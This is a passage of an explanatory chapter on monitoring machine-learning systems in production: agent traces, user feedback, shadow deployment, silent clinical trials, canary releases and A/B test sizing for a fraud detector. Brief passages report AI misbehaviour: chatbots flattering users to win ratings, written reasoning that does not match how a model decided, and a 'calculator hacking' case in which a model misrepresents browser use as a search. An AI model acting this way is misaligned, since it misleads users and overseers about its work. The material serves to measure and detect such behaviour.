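An agent is a language model that works through a task in several steps and can call other programs, known as tools. Its first input and final output are not enough to explain a failure, so teams also record a trace, a log of all the steps in one task under a shared identifier. For an agent that handles refunds, the trace might include:

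| Step | What to record |
|---|---|
| Request | The customer's message and the version of the prompt |
| Search | The search query, and the documents that came back, with their versions |
| Tool call | The order number and amount that the agent sent to the refund program, and the program's response |
| Reply | The text, the model version and settings, the time taken and the cost |

Suppose a customer should have received a $50 refund but got $20. The trace may show that the search step returned last year's policy, that the agent read the right policy but sent the wrong amount, or that the refund program reported an error which the agent ignored. Each fault needs a different fix, but the final message to the customer could be the same in all three cases.

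Some models write out their reasoning before they act. Teams can also record this text and use it to decide where to look for a fault, but it is weaker evidence than the tool calls because a model's written reasoning does not always match how it reached its answer.

Traces rarely cover the whole system. None of the 94 sources that Naveed and colleagues reviewed covers every part of a live product, from data preparation to the business result, so a team may lose track of a fault that crosses from one part to another. Much of the review's material on agents comes from outside academic research, including the websites of companies that sell monitoring tools, so published advice about what to record may partly reflect what those tools can do.

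### Explicit and implicit feedback

Explicit feedback is what users deliberately tell the team, such as a rating or a complaint. Implicit feedback is what the team infers from users' behaviour, such as whether they accept, edit or dismiss a suggestion, or come back the next week.

The main problem with explicit feedback is that few users give it, and those who do are not typical. Wu and Kästner tell their students to expect sparse feedback with a disproportionate share of complaints. Suppose a chatbot gives 9,000 good answers and 1,000 bad ones. If 1% of users who get a good answer press "thumbs up" and 5% of those who get a bad one press "thumbs down", the team receives 90 positive ratings and 50 negative ones. Only 64% of the ratings are positive, although 90% of the answers were good. If a pop-up asking for a rating after each successful task then raises the 1% to 3%, the share of positive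 ratings rises to 84% with no change in the answers. Ratings are therefore most useful for comparing two models over the same period and with the same buttons.

Some of the people a model affects have no way to rate its output. In Kästner's start-up story, the tool produces barely intelligible transcripts for conference speakers who use African American vernacular. The start-up learns of this only because a customer writes a blog post. The speakers are not the start-up's customers, so a rating button in the product would not have reached them.

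Implicit feedback covers far more people and takes no effort from them, but its meaning is often unclear, especially when the user does nothing. A customer who doesn't complain about a blocked payment may be a thief or may have used another card. A user who leaves a chatbot after one answer may be satisfied or may have given up. The team can partly separate these cases by recording what happens next. If the chatbot user phones the support line ten minutes later, the answer probably didn't help.

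Both kinds of feedback can also reward the wrong behaviour. A coding assistant such as GitHub Copilot could get a higher acceptance rate by offering only short, obvious suggestions. A chatbot that agrees with its users may get better ratings than one that corrects them. A transcription company could reduce edits by making its editor harder to use. A bank's fraud detector would score best by blocking nothing if the bank judged it only by complaints about blocked payments.

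A guardrail metric is one that would get worse if someone improved a proxy in the wrong way, so there is reason to pair each proxy with one. For a fraud detector, a bank could track complaints alongside fraud losses. For a coding assistant, a team could check how much of the accepted code remains a week later.

### A fault that engagement did not show

*SAGE* (Le, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes a case at LinkedIn where implicit feedback failed to reveal a serious fault. After a production incident, the rate of poor matches among the top ten job search results rose by 40% in a week. The ratio of jobs that users dismissed to jobs they applied for, which was LinkedIn's closest engagement-based proxy for relevance, barely moved.

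The team noticed the fault because it also graded search results directly. Product experts wrote a policy for judging how well a job matches a search, and graded a few hundred examples from 0 to 4. The team adjusted a large language model until its grades agreed closely with the experts', then trained a smaller model to reproduce those grades. The smaller model grades a new sample of live results every day, and results that score 0 or 1 count as poor matches. Grading by the large model would cost 92 times as much, and grading by people at least 154 times as much, so daily measurement at this volume would be impractical with either.

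Le and colleagues don't explain why the ratio stayed level, though they note that engagement data is slow to reveal subtle faults and tends to favour popular items. Another possible explanation is that dismissals and applications fell by the same proportion. If users normally dismiss 100 jobs and apply for 50, and worse results make them lose interest and do 20% less of both, they dismiss 80 and apply for 40, so the ratio is still 2. A team that uses a ratio should therefore record and watch both counts as well.

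This is a single incident, reported by the company's own engineers. The 40% is a relative increase, and the paper does not give the starting rate, so the rise could have been from 5% to 7% or from 20% to 28%. For job search, the grading model agreed with the experts nearly as well as they agreed with each other. It scored 0.72 and they scored 0.78, on a scale where 0 means no more agreement than chance and 1 means complete agreement. Grading errors could bias the level of the measure, but they would not easily explain a sudden jump unless the grading policy had changed. Le and colleagues recommend keeping numbered versions of the policy for this reason.

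How much the poor matches mattered to users is less clear. In two A/B experiments on job alerts, LinkedIn reduced the rate of poor matches by 29% and 51%, and daily users rose by 0.12% and 0.13%. This suggests that the grades measure something users care about. However, better matching also allowed LinkedIn to send more alerts, and the extra alerts alone may have brought some people back.

### Joining a prediction to its outcome

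A team can use a fraud report to judge a model only if it can connect the report to the model's prediction for that transaction. Datadog, which sells monitoring software, explains that a team must match each prediction with its ground truth, either by labelling the case by hand or by finding the outcome in data the team's own company already collects.

The system usually creates a unique identifier for each prediction. It logs this identifier with the inputs, score, versions and time, and passes it on with the decision. The payment number alone is not enough, because the system may score the same payment twice after a network failure, or score it with both A and B during a shadow deployment. When a cardholder reports fraud, the bank looks up the payment number and then finds the prediction that determined what happened to the payment.

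If some matches fail, the results can be badly wrong. Suppose B's log uses a new format for payment numbers, and the bank's software can match only half of the reports of frauds that B missed. B catches 1,500 frauds a day and misses 500, but the team sees only 250 of the misses. It calculates B's recall as 1,500 ÷ 1,750, or 86%, when the true figure is 75%. To detect such failures, the team should calculate the share of fraud reports that it can match to a prediction for each model version.

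Feedback can also be lost before it reaches the log. If an update to the bank's app breaks the complaint form, complaints about blocked payments fall to zero, and the detector seems to have improved. An unexpected improvement is therefore as suspect as an unexpected decline. The team can submit a test complaint after each release to check that it reaches the log.

Measuring return visits requires an identifier for the user as well as for the prediction. A random code can replace the user's name, but privacy law may still treat the records as personal data.

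### Sampling, storage and retention

Storage costs depend mostly on the kind of data. If the bank records two kilobytes for each payment, a million payments a day take up two gigabytes, or about 730 gigabytes a year, which is cheap to keep. An hour of uncompressed speech audio, at a quality typical for speech recognition, takes up about 115 megabytes, roughly 2,000 times as much as its transcript. Kästner asks students whether a company should record every live translation made by an augmented-reality app, and suggests sampling or summarising to reduce the volume.

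Storing only summaries takes the least space but allows the fewest analyses. For example, the spam filter could keep a running count of the comments it flags. The count would show a sudden increase, but nobody could later match individual decisions to authors' complaints or check whether the filter flagged more comments in one language than in another. Alternatively, the team could store the features and discard the raw data. It could then study individual cases, but it couldn't calculate a new feature that it thought of later.

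Simple random sampling works badly for rare events. If the bank kept 1% of the payments that A let through, it would keep about six of each day's 600 missed frauds. It can't pick out all 600 at the time because it doesn't yet know which payments are fraudulent. Since payment records are small, the bank can instead keep all of them until most labels have arrived, say for 90 days, and then delete all but the blocked payments, the reported frauds and 1% of the rest. That would leave about 13,600 of each day's million records. Each record should include its chance of selection so that the team can weight the sample when it builds a test set.

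For agents, the team should sample whole tasks, because a trace with missing steps is of little use. If all the programs select records by applying the same rule to the task's identifier, they will keep records of the same tasks.

The sample may also need to balance different parts of the product. LinkedIn shows jobs in emails, on its jobs page and in its main feed. For live experiments, Le and colleagues sample each channel separately so that the busiest don't dominate the results. To choose between models offline, they instead include extra examples of rare searches, such as those in foreign languages.

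The team should keep records for at least as long as the label delay, plus the time it needs to investigate. If the bank deleted its payment records after 30 days, it could never calculate recall at 60 days. Privacy law or a customer's contract may require earlier deletion, and the team then has to use a measure it can calculate sooner. Daily totals take up little space and usually identify nobody, so the team can keep them for years to show long-term trends.

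### What practitioners collect, and what they do with it

Van der Maden and colleagues interviewed 19 practitioners, 17 of whom said they collected feedback from users of their language-model products. Common methods were thumbs up or down and star ratings, but six of the practitioners doubted that such simple signals were useful. One who worked on legal research said that answers could go wrong in very specific ways, and a thumbs down did not show which. Some teams therefore added a menu of likely reasons for dissatisfaction.

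Others watched people use the product. A practitioner who worked on a voice assistant for cars described sessions in which the assistant did something only roughly related to the request. The engineers considered this a bug, but the user was delighted and thought the assistant had done exactly what they wanted. A log would have recorded the action but not the disagreement about it.

The practitioners also relied heavily on human judgement. Fifteen worked with experts in the product's subject, and 12 began with "vibe checks", in which they tried the product and noted their impressions. Thirteen used some kind of automated test, but only three used a language model as a judge. The interviews took place between February and May 2025, and the researchers recruited partly through their own professional networks, so these counts don't reliably show how common each practice is today.

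The teams often couldn't act on the results they collected. Van der Maden and colleagues call this the results-actionability gap, and found it in 17 of the 19 interviews. Some feedback was too general. One tester, a young Black woman, told a team that its chatbot seemed patronizing. The team accepted this but didn't know whether to change the prompt, the chatbot's persona or the length of its replies. Precise scores could be just as unhelpful. One designer pointed out that a team will struggle to improve if it scores 4.6 out of ten and doesn't know why.

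Sometimes nobody had decided what a bad result would mean. One practitioner's team measured groundedness, the extent to which the source documents support the chatbot's answers. When she asked what the team would do if the score was 0.5, the best answer she got was that they would watch the trend. No one would say whether they would withdraw the product if the score was bad. Another practitioner said that when problems were found late in development, teams released the product anyway and the problems remained.

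Van der Maden and colleagues suggest several remedies, based on what the more successful teams did and on earlier research. One is to write down, for each part of the system, its most likely failure, how the team would detect it and what the team could change in response. In effect, this adds a fourth step to Kästner's three. For the refund agent, the list might look like this:

| Part | Likely failure | How to detect it | What to change |
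|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Returns an outdated policy | Compare the document's version with the current one | Remove old documents from the search index |
| Model | Misreads the correct policy | Have staff grade a weekly sample of replies | Reword the prompt or try another model |
| Refund call | Sends the wrong amount | Compare the amount with the order record | Limit the amount in ordinary code |

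Another suggestion is to ask experts both whether an answer is wrong and why, and to discuss their reasons in a short weekly meeting. The discussion might trace a complaint like "patronizing" to a problem the team can fix, such as answers that explain terms the user has already used correctly.

The researchers also recommend changing one thing at a time and measuring the effect of each change before making the next. There is little evidence for any of these remedies beyond the teams' own accounts, but they are easy to try. Changing one thing at a time depends on good records, because the team can compare the answers before and after a change only if the log shows which version of each part produced them.

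## Running the new model in shadow

The bank uses an offline test to learn how model B would have scored past payments. Shadow deployment shows how B handles today's payments on the live system, while customers still get model A's decisions.

### How both models score the same payment

For each payment, the system:

1. copies the request and sends it to both models;
2. blocks the payment or lets it through on A's score alone, without waiting for B;
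3. logs both models' scores, inputs, versions and response times under one identifier;
4. stops B's score from setting off any action.

*Testing in Production* also lists the method as "traffic teeing". A model "flags" a payment when its score is above the blocking threshold, whether or not the bank acts on it.

Step 4 takes the most care because a score can trigger many actions, such as freezing a card, texting the cardholder or writing to a database. Engineers will probably remember the text message, but a counter is easier to miss. Suppose both models use the number of payments a card has made in the past hour, and the scoring code adds one to a shared counter each time it runs. With both models running, the counter records every payment twice, and A, which still makes the real decisions, starts blocking honest customers. The shadow copy is safer with read-only access to live data and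 its own place to write.

B can also harm A when the two share machines. Uber's *Continuous Integration and Deployment for Machine Learning Online Serving and Models* (2021) explains that the company loads several models into one container, a package of software that runs as a unit, so a bad model can make requests to the others fail. Uber therefore first loads each new model separately and has it score example data.

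### Limiting the load and the cost

Running both models roughly doubles the computing needed for scoring, and Uber's shadow tests usually last days or weeks. Uber limits the extra computing in several ways. The old and new models share most of their features, so the system fetches only the extra ones for the new model. It runs the new model only on requests whose results it will log, and it can pause shadow models when the service is under heavy load. Pausing protects customers, but the test then misses the busiest hours, when a slow model would do the most damage. A team that relies on pausing should therefore test the new model's speed under heavy load separately.

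The bank could also save money by running B on only a sample of payments. As with a small canary release, this can expose a crash but is a poor test of fraud detection, because a 1% sample would include only about 35 payments a week that B flags and A does not.

### Faults that show in the log

| Fault | How it shows |
|---|---|
| Crash | B returns an error or no score |
| Slow response | B's slowest answers exceed the time limit for a payment |
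| Features computed differently | B's logged inputs differ from what the training code produces for the same payments |
| Shift in output | B flags 6,000 payments a day when the offline test predicted 3,000 |

None of these checks needs labels. Uber's *Raising the Bar on ML Model Deployment Safety* describes a fully automated form of shadow deployment that runs by default for supported uses and is mainly used to detect shifts in output.

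The most valuable problems found in shadow are often differences between training and live features, because an offline test can't reveal them if it uses the same data preparation as training. Missing values are a common cause. For example, the training code might leave a missing country blank while the live code fills in a zero. Uber requires training and live code to treat missing values identically, and it records each numeric feature's average, percentiles and share of missing values during training to compare with live data. Comparing averages can still miss errors that cancel out, so the payment-by-payment check against the training code is still needed.

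Sometimes the code is the same but the data arrives later than the team assumed. *Development of a machine learning model* describes a model that predicts demand for intensive care beds at a large NHS trust. Information from patients' pre-surgery assessments was less complete in live data than in records extracted afterwards, apparently because it became available only later. A version of the model that relied on this information lost more accuracy in live testing than a simpler version. The simpler version did worse than the hospital's existing planning system on the extracted records but better on live data.

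A difference in file format caused another hospital model to fail in shadow. Kwong, Erdman and colleagues (2022), in *The silent trial*, tested a model that uses ultrasound images to predict which infants with a swollen kidney will need surgery. "Silent trial" is the usual medical name for a shadow deployment, in which clinicians don't see the model's output. The model's AUROC had been 0.90 on a random fifth of the original images, but on 523 kidneys in the silent trial it was 0.50, no better than chance, and the model flagged every kidney.

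The researchers suspected three differences in the new data: the patients were younger, more of the blocked kidneys were on the right, and the images looked different. Giving the model each patient's age and the side of the kidney raised the AUROC only to 0.51. Then the team noticed that the original images were JPEG files and the new ones were PNGs. Converting the new images to JPEGs before the model read them raised the AUROC to about 0.85, with no retraining. Because the researchers had found this fix by experimenting on the trial data, they needed fresh cases to confirm it. After retraining on both sets of images, the model scored 0.91 on another 711 kidneys.

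### A week of payments

Suppose the bank runs B in shadow for a week:

| | B flags | B does not flag | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **A flags (blocked)** | 17,500 | 3,500 | 21,000 |
| **A does not flag (let through)** | 3,500 | 6,975,500 | 6,979,000 |
| **Total** | 21,000 | 6,979,000 | 7,000,000 |

The models agree on 6,993,000 of the 7,000,000 payments, or 99.9%. Switching would still matter, because one in six of B's flags is on a payment that A let through. As with accuracy, the figure is high because nearly all payments are legitimate. Even if the two models had no flags in common, they would disagree on only 42,000 payments and still agree on 99.4%.

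To find out which model is better, the bank needs to know which of the payments they disagree on were fraudulent. It let through the 3,500 that only B flagged. Over the next two months, chargebacks (bank reversals of payments that cardholders dispute) showed that 1,900 of these payments were fraudulent, so 54% of B's extra flags were correct.

The bank blocked the 3,500 payments that only A flagged, so they can't result in chargebacks. It also blocked the 17,500 that both models flagged, but those matter less here because B would block them too. Researchers use the term "selective-labels problem" for cases like this, where the current system's decisions determine which outcomes anyone can observe.

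Since both models flag the same number of payments, B catches more fraud if fewer than 1,900 of A's extra flags were correct. From the chargebacks alone, that number could be anything from 0 to 3,500, so switching to B could catch anywhere from 1,900 more frauds a week to 1,600 fewer. In this invented example, the number is 1,200, so B would catch 700 more frauds a week, or 100 a day, but the bank does not know this.

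Two tempting shortcuts give opposite answers:

| How the bank treats blocked payments | A's apparent recall | B's apparent recall |
|---|---|---|
| Leaves them out, because they have no chargeback record | 0 of 4,200 (0%) | 1,900 of 4,200 (45%) |
| Counts them all as fraud | 21,000 of 25,200 (83%) | 19,400 of 25,200 (77%) |

Leaving out the blocked payments would favour almost any new model, including a bad one, because the only frauds left are those that A missed. Counting every blocked payment as fraud would favour A, because it treats A's mistaken blocks as correct.

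The bank can find out whether some of the blocked payments were fraudulent by texting the cardholders or having investigators examine a sample. Some cardholders won't reply, though, and a thief who has taken over an account may confirm that the payment was genuine. A more reliable but more expensive method is to let a few randomly chosen flagged payments through and see whether they turn out to be fraudulent.

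The shadow log also has no record of how people would have reacted to B. Of the 3,500 payments that only B flagged, 1,600 were legitimate. If B had been live, some of those customers would have complained or switched to another bank's card, and the thieves behind the other 1,900 might have changed their methods.

### Silent trials in medicine

A hospital often has no model A already in use. If nobody acts on any model's predictions during the first silent run, those predictions don't affect patients' outcomes, although doctors' own treatment still does. The first silent run can therefore give cleaner labels than the hospital will get later. *Clinical AI Beyond Development* (El Arab, Mustafa and colleagues, 2026) reviews research showing that a model can appear to get worse after release because staff act on its warnings and prevent the outcomes it predicted.

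Hospitals also need to run these trials for much longer than banks do, because they have fewer cases. *Clinically-applicable prediction of hospital stay and patient similarity retrieval in paediatric cardiology* reports a six-month silent run at Great Ormond Street Hospital in London of a model that predicts how long children with heart conditions will stay in hospital. The run covered 1,052 admissions, a number of cases that the payment detector handles in about a minute and a half.

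*From prediction to practice* (McMahon, Kluckert and colleagues, 2026) describes a 13-month silent test of a model that predicts which patients will miss an MRI scan at a Zurich hospital. The model's AUROC fell from 0.65 offline to 0.61 on 5,882 new appointments. One cause was drift in how staff recorded appointments. An empty field for the appointment's reason had been one of the model's strongest predictors of a no-show, but staff left it empty less and less often over the years.

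The hospital then used the model to choose patients for a reminder call. On calling days, the researchers randomly assigned high-risk patients to a call or no call, and they added high-risk patients from other days to the no-call group. Of the 274 patients staff tried to call, 21.9% missed their appointments, compared with 22.0% of the 460 in the no-call group. Staff failed to reach 42% of the people they called. Those who answered attended more often, but they may have been more reliable anyway. The silent test had measured the predictions fairly well, but it could not have shown that the calls would make no difference.

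A fall in performance like the one in Zurich seems to be common. El Arab and colleagues found that good offline results often did not last in prospective tests or at other hospitals, although one model whose output was hidden from clinicians stayed stable. Their review covers only 18 studies of all kinds, many in radiology and most from high-income countries, so it can't show how often silent trials expose a serious fault.

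There is little agreement on how to run a shadow trial. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports on a review, led by the university's researchers, that found no formal guidelines and large differences in what the trials measured. Some trials used measures with no clinical value, and others gave no details of how the model performed in a clinical setting. An international project called CANAIRI is now writing guidance.

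### Conversations and agents

Shadow deployment works well when each request is independent, as a payment is. In a conversation, it has the same limit as a test on stored chats, because the user's next message answers the old model. If the old model asks for an order number while the new model, in shadow, offers a refund, the number the customer then types makes no sense as a reply to the new model.

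Teams can still compare one reply at a time, as they do offline, but the new model needs the whole conversation up to that point, because the last message alone is often not the full request. *Beyond the Final Prompt* (2026) reports an experiment in which removing the earlier messages materially changed 44.7% of a model's answers. However, the new model always continues a conversation that the live model has steered, so if one of its earlier replies would have confused the customer, that confusion never appears in the test.

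OpenAI tests new models in this way on stored conversations rather than live ones. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, had new models write replies in real ChatGPT conversations and measured how often 20 kinds of bad behaviour occurred. After release, they compared these rates with those in live use. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) gives the typical error as a factor of 1.5, so a true rate of 10 in 100,000 might be predicted as 15 or about 7.

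The method was most useful where behaviour changed. For GPT-5.4, assuming that the previous model's rates would continue worked about as well overall, because many rates hardly changed. The worst prediction was for "calculator hacking", where a model uses its web browser as a calculator but presents this as a search. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 and later found 35.2, 21 times as many. Most of the largest errors came from differences between the test system and the live one, the same kind of problem as the kidney model's image files. In early experiments, simulating several turns instead of one did not noticeably improve the predictions.

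Agents are harder to run in shadow because they take actions. If the shadow model, B, calls the refund program, the system has to block the refund, but B still needs a response from the program before it can take its next step. Returning the result from the live model, A, won't help if B's request was for a different amount.

An agent that only reads avoids this problem. In *An agentic AI system enhances clinical detection of immune-related adverse events*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a group of language-model agents silently for three months to look for side effects of cancer treatment in 884 clinical notes. The system's F1, a score from 0 to 1 that combines precision and recall, was 0.92 for current side effects offline and 0.72 in silent use, though the 0.72 also covered harder questions, such as what had caused the side effects. The system cost about two cents a note, or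 less than $20 for the whole trial. At that price per request, a million requests a day would cost about $20,000 a day.

Agents that do act can be tested with simulated tools. Williams and colleagues took 120,000 records of OpenAI staff using a coding agent and had a second language model generate the tools' responses. Another model then judged which of two records, one real and one simulated, was real. When the simulator had no extra help, the judge chose wrongly only 11.6% of the time. The researchers then gave the simulator the original record, a copy of the code from that moment, a database of past tool responses and read-only access to network services. This raised the judge's error rate to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected from guessing. However, the judge and the simulator were both based on GPT-5.4, so they may have missed some of the same flaws.

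Another option is to simulate the whole job. *CARE* (Jiang, Lei and colleagues, 2026) describes how the delivery company Meituan tests its customer-service agent on simulated cases built from its current written procedures. The test checks the simulated business records to see whether a refund happened, rather than relying on what the agent told the customer. It then inspects each run's trace for other faults. The success rate alone would have shown little of the agent's improvement over five rounds of retraining. It rose only from 93.0% to 94.1% in the simulation, while the share of runs with a confirmed fault fell from 6.42% to 1.97%. In live use, customer satisfaction went from 4.6 percentage points below that of the model being replaced to 1.7 above.

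### Deciding that the model is ready

A team should set the pass marks for a shadow deployment before it starts, as it does for an offline test. For faults such as crashes, a clean result is stronger evidence the more requests B has handled. If B handles n requests without a crash, the team can be about 95% confident that its crash rate is below 3 ÷ n. That limit is about one in 2.3 million after a week of payments and about one in 300 after 884 clinical notes. The formula assumes that crashes occur at random, so it can't rule out a fault that appears only at the end of the month.

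The pass mark for accuracy depends on which mistakes do the most harm. Kwong and colleagues set the kidney model's threshold to aim for a recall of 90%, because the clinicians considered a missed blockage especially harmful. In the second silent trial its recall was 97%, but it flagged nearly half of the kidneys that didn't need surgery. The researchers then checked recall by sex, side of the body, ultrasound machine and postal area, and it was above 90% in every group where they could measure it. Some of those groups were tiny. The 100% recall for girls was measured on six blocked kidneys, and a model that missed a third of such cases would still catch all six about 9% of the time.

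Large companies may also track whether teams run these tests. Uber has more than 400 active uses of machine learning, and by the second half of 2025, more than 75% of the critical online ones included shadow testing. Uber gives each family of models a safety score that includes the share of releases tested in shadow, and teams that run their own live experiments instead get full credit. The score measures whether the checks are in place, not how well a particular model did in them.

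A good shadow result usually leads to a further test rather than full release. *Systematic prioritisation of AI-detected chest X-ray abnormalities for optimised lung cancer detection* describes an NHS project that used its shadow results to adjust the settings of a chest X-ray system and to prepare a safety case, a documented argument that the system is safe to use. For agents in pathology laboratories, *Agentic AI workflows in anatomic pathology* recommends a pilot next, in which a person approves the agent's actions, the agent has limited permissions and staff have a tested fallback. At Meituan, a new version must at least match the current one on the combined simulation and inspection score. It must then perform well in a comparison on live customers, and a person makes the final decision.

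## Releasing to some users and running an A/B experiment

A shadow deployment can't show how customers react to model B, or how many of the payments that only A blocks are fraudulent. To find out, the bank has to let B make some of the decisions. It usually checks for harm first with a canary release, which should be small and short. It then estimates the benefit with an A/B experiment, which must be large enough to measure a small difference.

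Teams often treat releasing to some users and running an A/B experiment alike. Xu, Duan and Huang (2018) described LinkedIn's practice in *SQR*, when the company was running more than 5,000 experiments a year. An average change went through four stages of about six days each, and teams waited almost as long at 5% of users as at 50%. Many waited at 5% in the hope of a statistically significant result, which a stage that small was unlikely to give. Xu and colleagues advise teams to leave the small stages as soon as the risk looks low and spend their time at the stage that gives the most precise measurement.

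### The canary release

For the payment detector, the stages might be:

| Stage | Payments a day on B | Duration | What the bank checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canary, 1% | 10,000 | One day | Crashes, slow responses, number of blocks |
| Canary, 5% | 50,000 | One day, including the busiest hours | The same, plus complaints |
| A/B experiment, 5% on each model | 50,000 | At least 18 days | Missed fraud and guardrail metrics |
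| Wider release, 20%, 50%, then 100% | 200,000 to 1,000,000 | Up to a day each | Whether the servers can handle the load |

Releasing to 1% of users reveals only large faults. Spotify's *What is a Canary Release?* gives the examples of a fivefold rise in crashes and a 200-millisecond slowdown.

The bank should write its stop rules before the canary starts. For example, it expects B to block about 30 of the first 10,000 payments. The count will usually fall between 19 and 41 because of random variation, so the bank could stop the release if B blocks more than 50. If a fault made B block twice as many payments as intended, the count would be about 60, and the rule would probably catch it.

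Most stop rules should compare B with A over the same hours. Google warns against comparing the system before and after a release, because a Monday would look different from the weekend before it regardless of the model. According to *canary analysis* (2018), Google's Canary Analysis Service automatically checks whether the canary is meaningfully worse than a control group over the same period, not whether the system is healthy in absolute terms. The bank also needs some absolute limits, because if B overloads a database that A also uses, both models slow down and comparing them would not reveal the problem.

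If a canary runs for 30 minutes but the bank measures errors over the past hour, the result includes errors from before the canary began. Google also suggests using no more than about a dozen metrics, because each needs a carefully chosen limit and engineers start to ignore a canary that raises too many false alarms.

Rollback means returning the affected traffic to the old model. It is fastest if A is still running, because the bank only has to change where it sends the payments. Rollback doesn't undo what B has already done, though. The bank still has to find the customers whose cards B froze by mistake, and A may not be able to read data that B stored in a new format. The bank would benefit from practising a rollback before it needs one.

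There is little public evidence on how much harm canary releases prevent. The navigation app company Waze estimated that they can prevent a quarter of all incidents on its services, according to Davidovich and Chamley's *Canary analysis*. That estimate covers software releases in general.

A canary can also miss rare faults. If a fault affects a share p of payments, the chance that it affects none of n payments is (1 − p)ⁿ. With p = 0.03% and n = 10,000, that chance is about 5%. So after 10,000 payments without a given fault, the bank can be 95% confident only that the fault affects less than about 0.03% of payments, which is the 3 ÷ n limit again. At full traffic, a fault just under that limit would still affect nearly 300 payments a day. The calculation also applies only to faults that the bank would notice at once, which excludes missed fraud.

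### Designing the A/B experiment

The bank first chooses the unit of assignment, which is what it randomly assigns to A or B. It could assign each payment separately, but a customer whose payment B blocked might then try again and get A, and the bank couldn't attribute the outcome to either model alone. Assigning customers instead avoids this. Software typically computes a fixed, random-looking number from the customer's number and the experiment's name, and uses it to choose the model, so the same customer always gets the same one.

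The main metric, which decides the experiment, is missed fraud, the share of all payments that are both let through by the model and reported as fraud within 60 days. The rate is 600 in a million, or 0.06%, under A and 0.05% under B. This metric avoids the selective-labels problem of the shadow test, because the bank only has to count the frauds that got through in each group. Money lost would be closer to what the bank cares about, but a few very large frauds could dominate the total, so the experiment would have to run longer.

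A model that blocked every payment would miss no fraud, so the experiment needs guardrail metrics. For the payment detector, these might be legitimate payments blocked, response time, and missed fraud at cash machines.

Each guardrail needs a margin. The bank might accept B only if it can rule out a rise of more than 0.02 percentage points in the share of honest payments blocked, or 200 more blocked payments a day. "No significant increase" would be a poor rule, because a very small experiment almost never finds a significant increase, even when there is a real one.

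### How many payments the experiment needs

Suppose each group has n payments and the outcome has variance σ². The average for each group then has variance σ² ÷ n, and the difference between the two averages has variance 2σ² ÷ n. The standard error of the difference is the square root of its variance, √(2σ² ÷ n).

As in the offline test, the bank looks for a difference of about two standard errors (more precisely 1.96), which it calls significant at the 5% level. It also wants an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of size δ, a chance known as the experiment's power. For this, δ has to lie another 0.84 standard errors beyond the threshold, because a normally distributed result has an 80% chance of landing above a point 0.84 standard errors below its mean. Therefore:

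δ = (1.96 + 0.84) × √(2σ² ÷ n)

n = 2 × 2.8² × σ² ÷ δ² ≈ 16σ² ÷ δ²

Zhou, Lu and Shallah (2023) call this a widely adopted rule of thumb in both academia and industry. For a yes-or-no outcome with rate p, the variance is p(1 − p). Missed fraud averages 0.055% across the two models, so the variance is about 0.00055, and the effect is 0.06% − 0.05% = 0.0001:

n ≈ 16 × 0.00055 ÷ 0.0001² = 880,000 payments in each group

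At 5% of traffic per group, or 50,000 payments a day, this takes about 18 days. The bank then has to wait 60 days for fraud reports on the last payments, so it gets the answer after about 78 days. It can return everyone to model A while it waits.

Counting only the frauds reported within two weeks may be faster. If half of the missed frauds are reported by then, the measured rate and effect both halve, and each group needs 1,760,000 payments. That takes 49 days, with 35 days of traffic and 14 of waiting. The comparison is fair only if customers report fraud equally quickly in both groups.

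The bank could also put half of its traffic on each model and collect enough payments in two days. B would handle the same 880,000 payments either way, so the total risk is similar, but with the smaller share, harm that appears slowly has more time to show before B has handled many payments. A small share isn't always safer. Xu and colleagues give the example of a change that reduces revenue by 1%. At LinkedIn, a two-day test on 50% of users would detect the loss and lose less revenue than a two-week test on 10%, which would not detect it.

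Another option is to compare B's 5% of payments with the 95% still on A. This would take only about nine days, because A's average would have almost no random error. Equal groups are safer if the models retrain during the experiment, because otherwise the model with more traffic would have more of its own data to train on.

The required sample size depends most on the size of the effect, because halving the effect quadruples the sample needed. If B missed 588 frauds a day instead of 500, the bank would need about 66 million payments per group, which would take more than four months with half of its traffic on each model.

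Changes to websites usually have small effects. Kohavi, Linowski and colleagues (2026), in *Power Analysis is Essential*, say that the improvements they have seen across thousands of experiments are typically under 1% and rarely over 2% or 3%. They were therefore sceptical of a published experiment in which rounding the corners of web elements raised clicks by 55%. The experiment had only 919 visits, but detecting a 2% improvement would have required about 516,000 users per group. When Kohavi and colleagues repeated the test on three websites with more than 7 million users in total, the average improvement was 0.21%, which could easily be due to chance.

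An experiment also needs more observations when the outcome it measures is rare. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Variance and significance in large-scale online services* (2016) suggests dividing an outcome's standard deviation by its average. The lower this ratio, the more information each observation carries. The ratio is 1 for an outcome that happens half the time and about 43 for missed fraud.

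### Why payments by one customer are not independent

The calculation above assumes that payments are independent, but a thief with a stolen card usually makes several, and a model that misses the first will probably miss the next. Suppose every thief who gets past the model makes three payments before the cardholder notices. The 600 missed frauds a day then come from 200 thefts. This triples the variance of the count, so each group needs about 2.6 million payments, or 53 days at 5% of traffic.

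If the bank ignores this, its standard error will be too small and it will find too many false improvements. It should calculate one set of totals per customer, the unit it assigned, and estimate the error from how those totals vary. When an experiment assigns users but measures visits, Kohavi and colleagues recommend the delta method, a standard formula for the error of a ratio such as frauds per payment. The bootstrap also works if it resamples whole customers.

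Running an experiment for twice as long improves precision less than including twice as many users. *Setting the duration of online A/B experiments* (2024) points out that precision depends on both the number of users and the length of the test. At LinkedIn, a one-week test on 10% of users gave a more precise result than a two-week test on 5%, because many of the second week's visitors had already appeared in the first. This applies less to missed fraud, since each week's thefts mostly involve new cards.

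The usual minimum of a week applies even if the experiment has enough users after a day. Xu and colleagues note that a one-day test gives too much weight to the heaviest users, who are the most likely to visit on any given day.

### Reading the result

Suppose the bank has 880,000 payments per group, all at least 60 days old, and that A missed 528 frauds and B missed 440. If the payments were independent, the standard error of the difference would be √(528 + 440), or about 31 frauds. The 95% confidence interval would run from 27 to 149 fewer missed frauds under B. At full traffic, that is about 30 to 170 fewer a day.

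The bank might have agreed on this decision rule in advance:

- Release B if the whole interval for missed fraud shows an improvement and every guardrail stays within its margin.
- Keep A if B breaks a guardrail, however much fraud it catches.
- Keep A if the interval includes zero, unless B has another advantage, such as lower cost, and the bank can rule out an important increase in fraud.

The confidence interval is more useful than the word "significant" because it shows how large the gain could be. Catching 30 more frauds a day might not justify a model that costs twice as much to run, but catching 170 more might.

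### Common failures

#### Unequal group sizes

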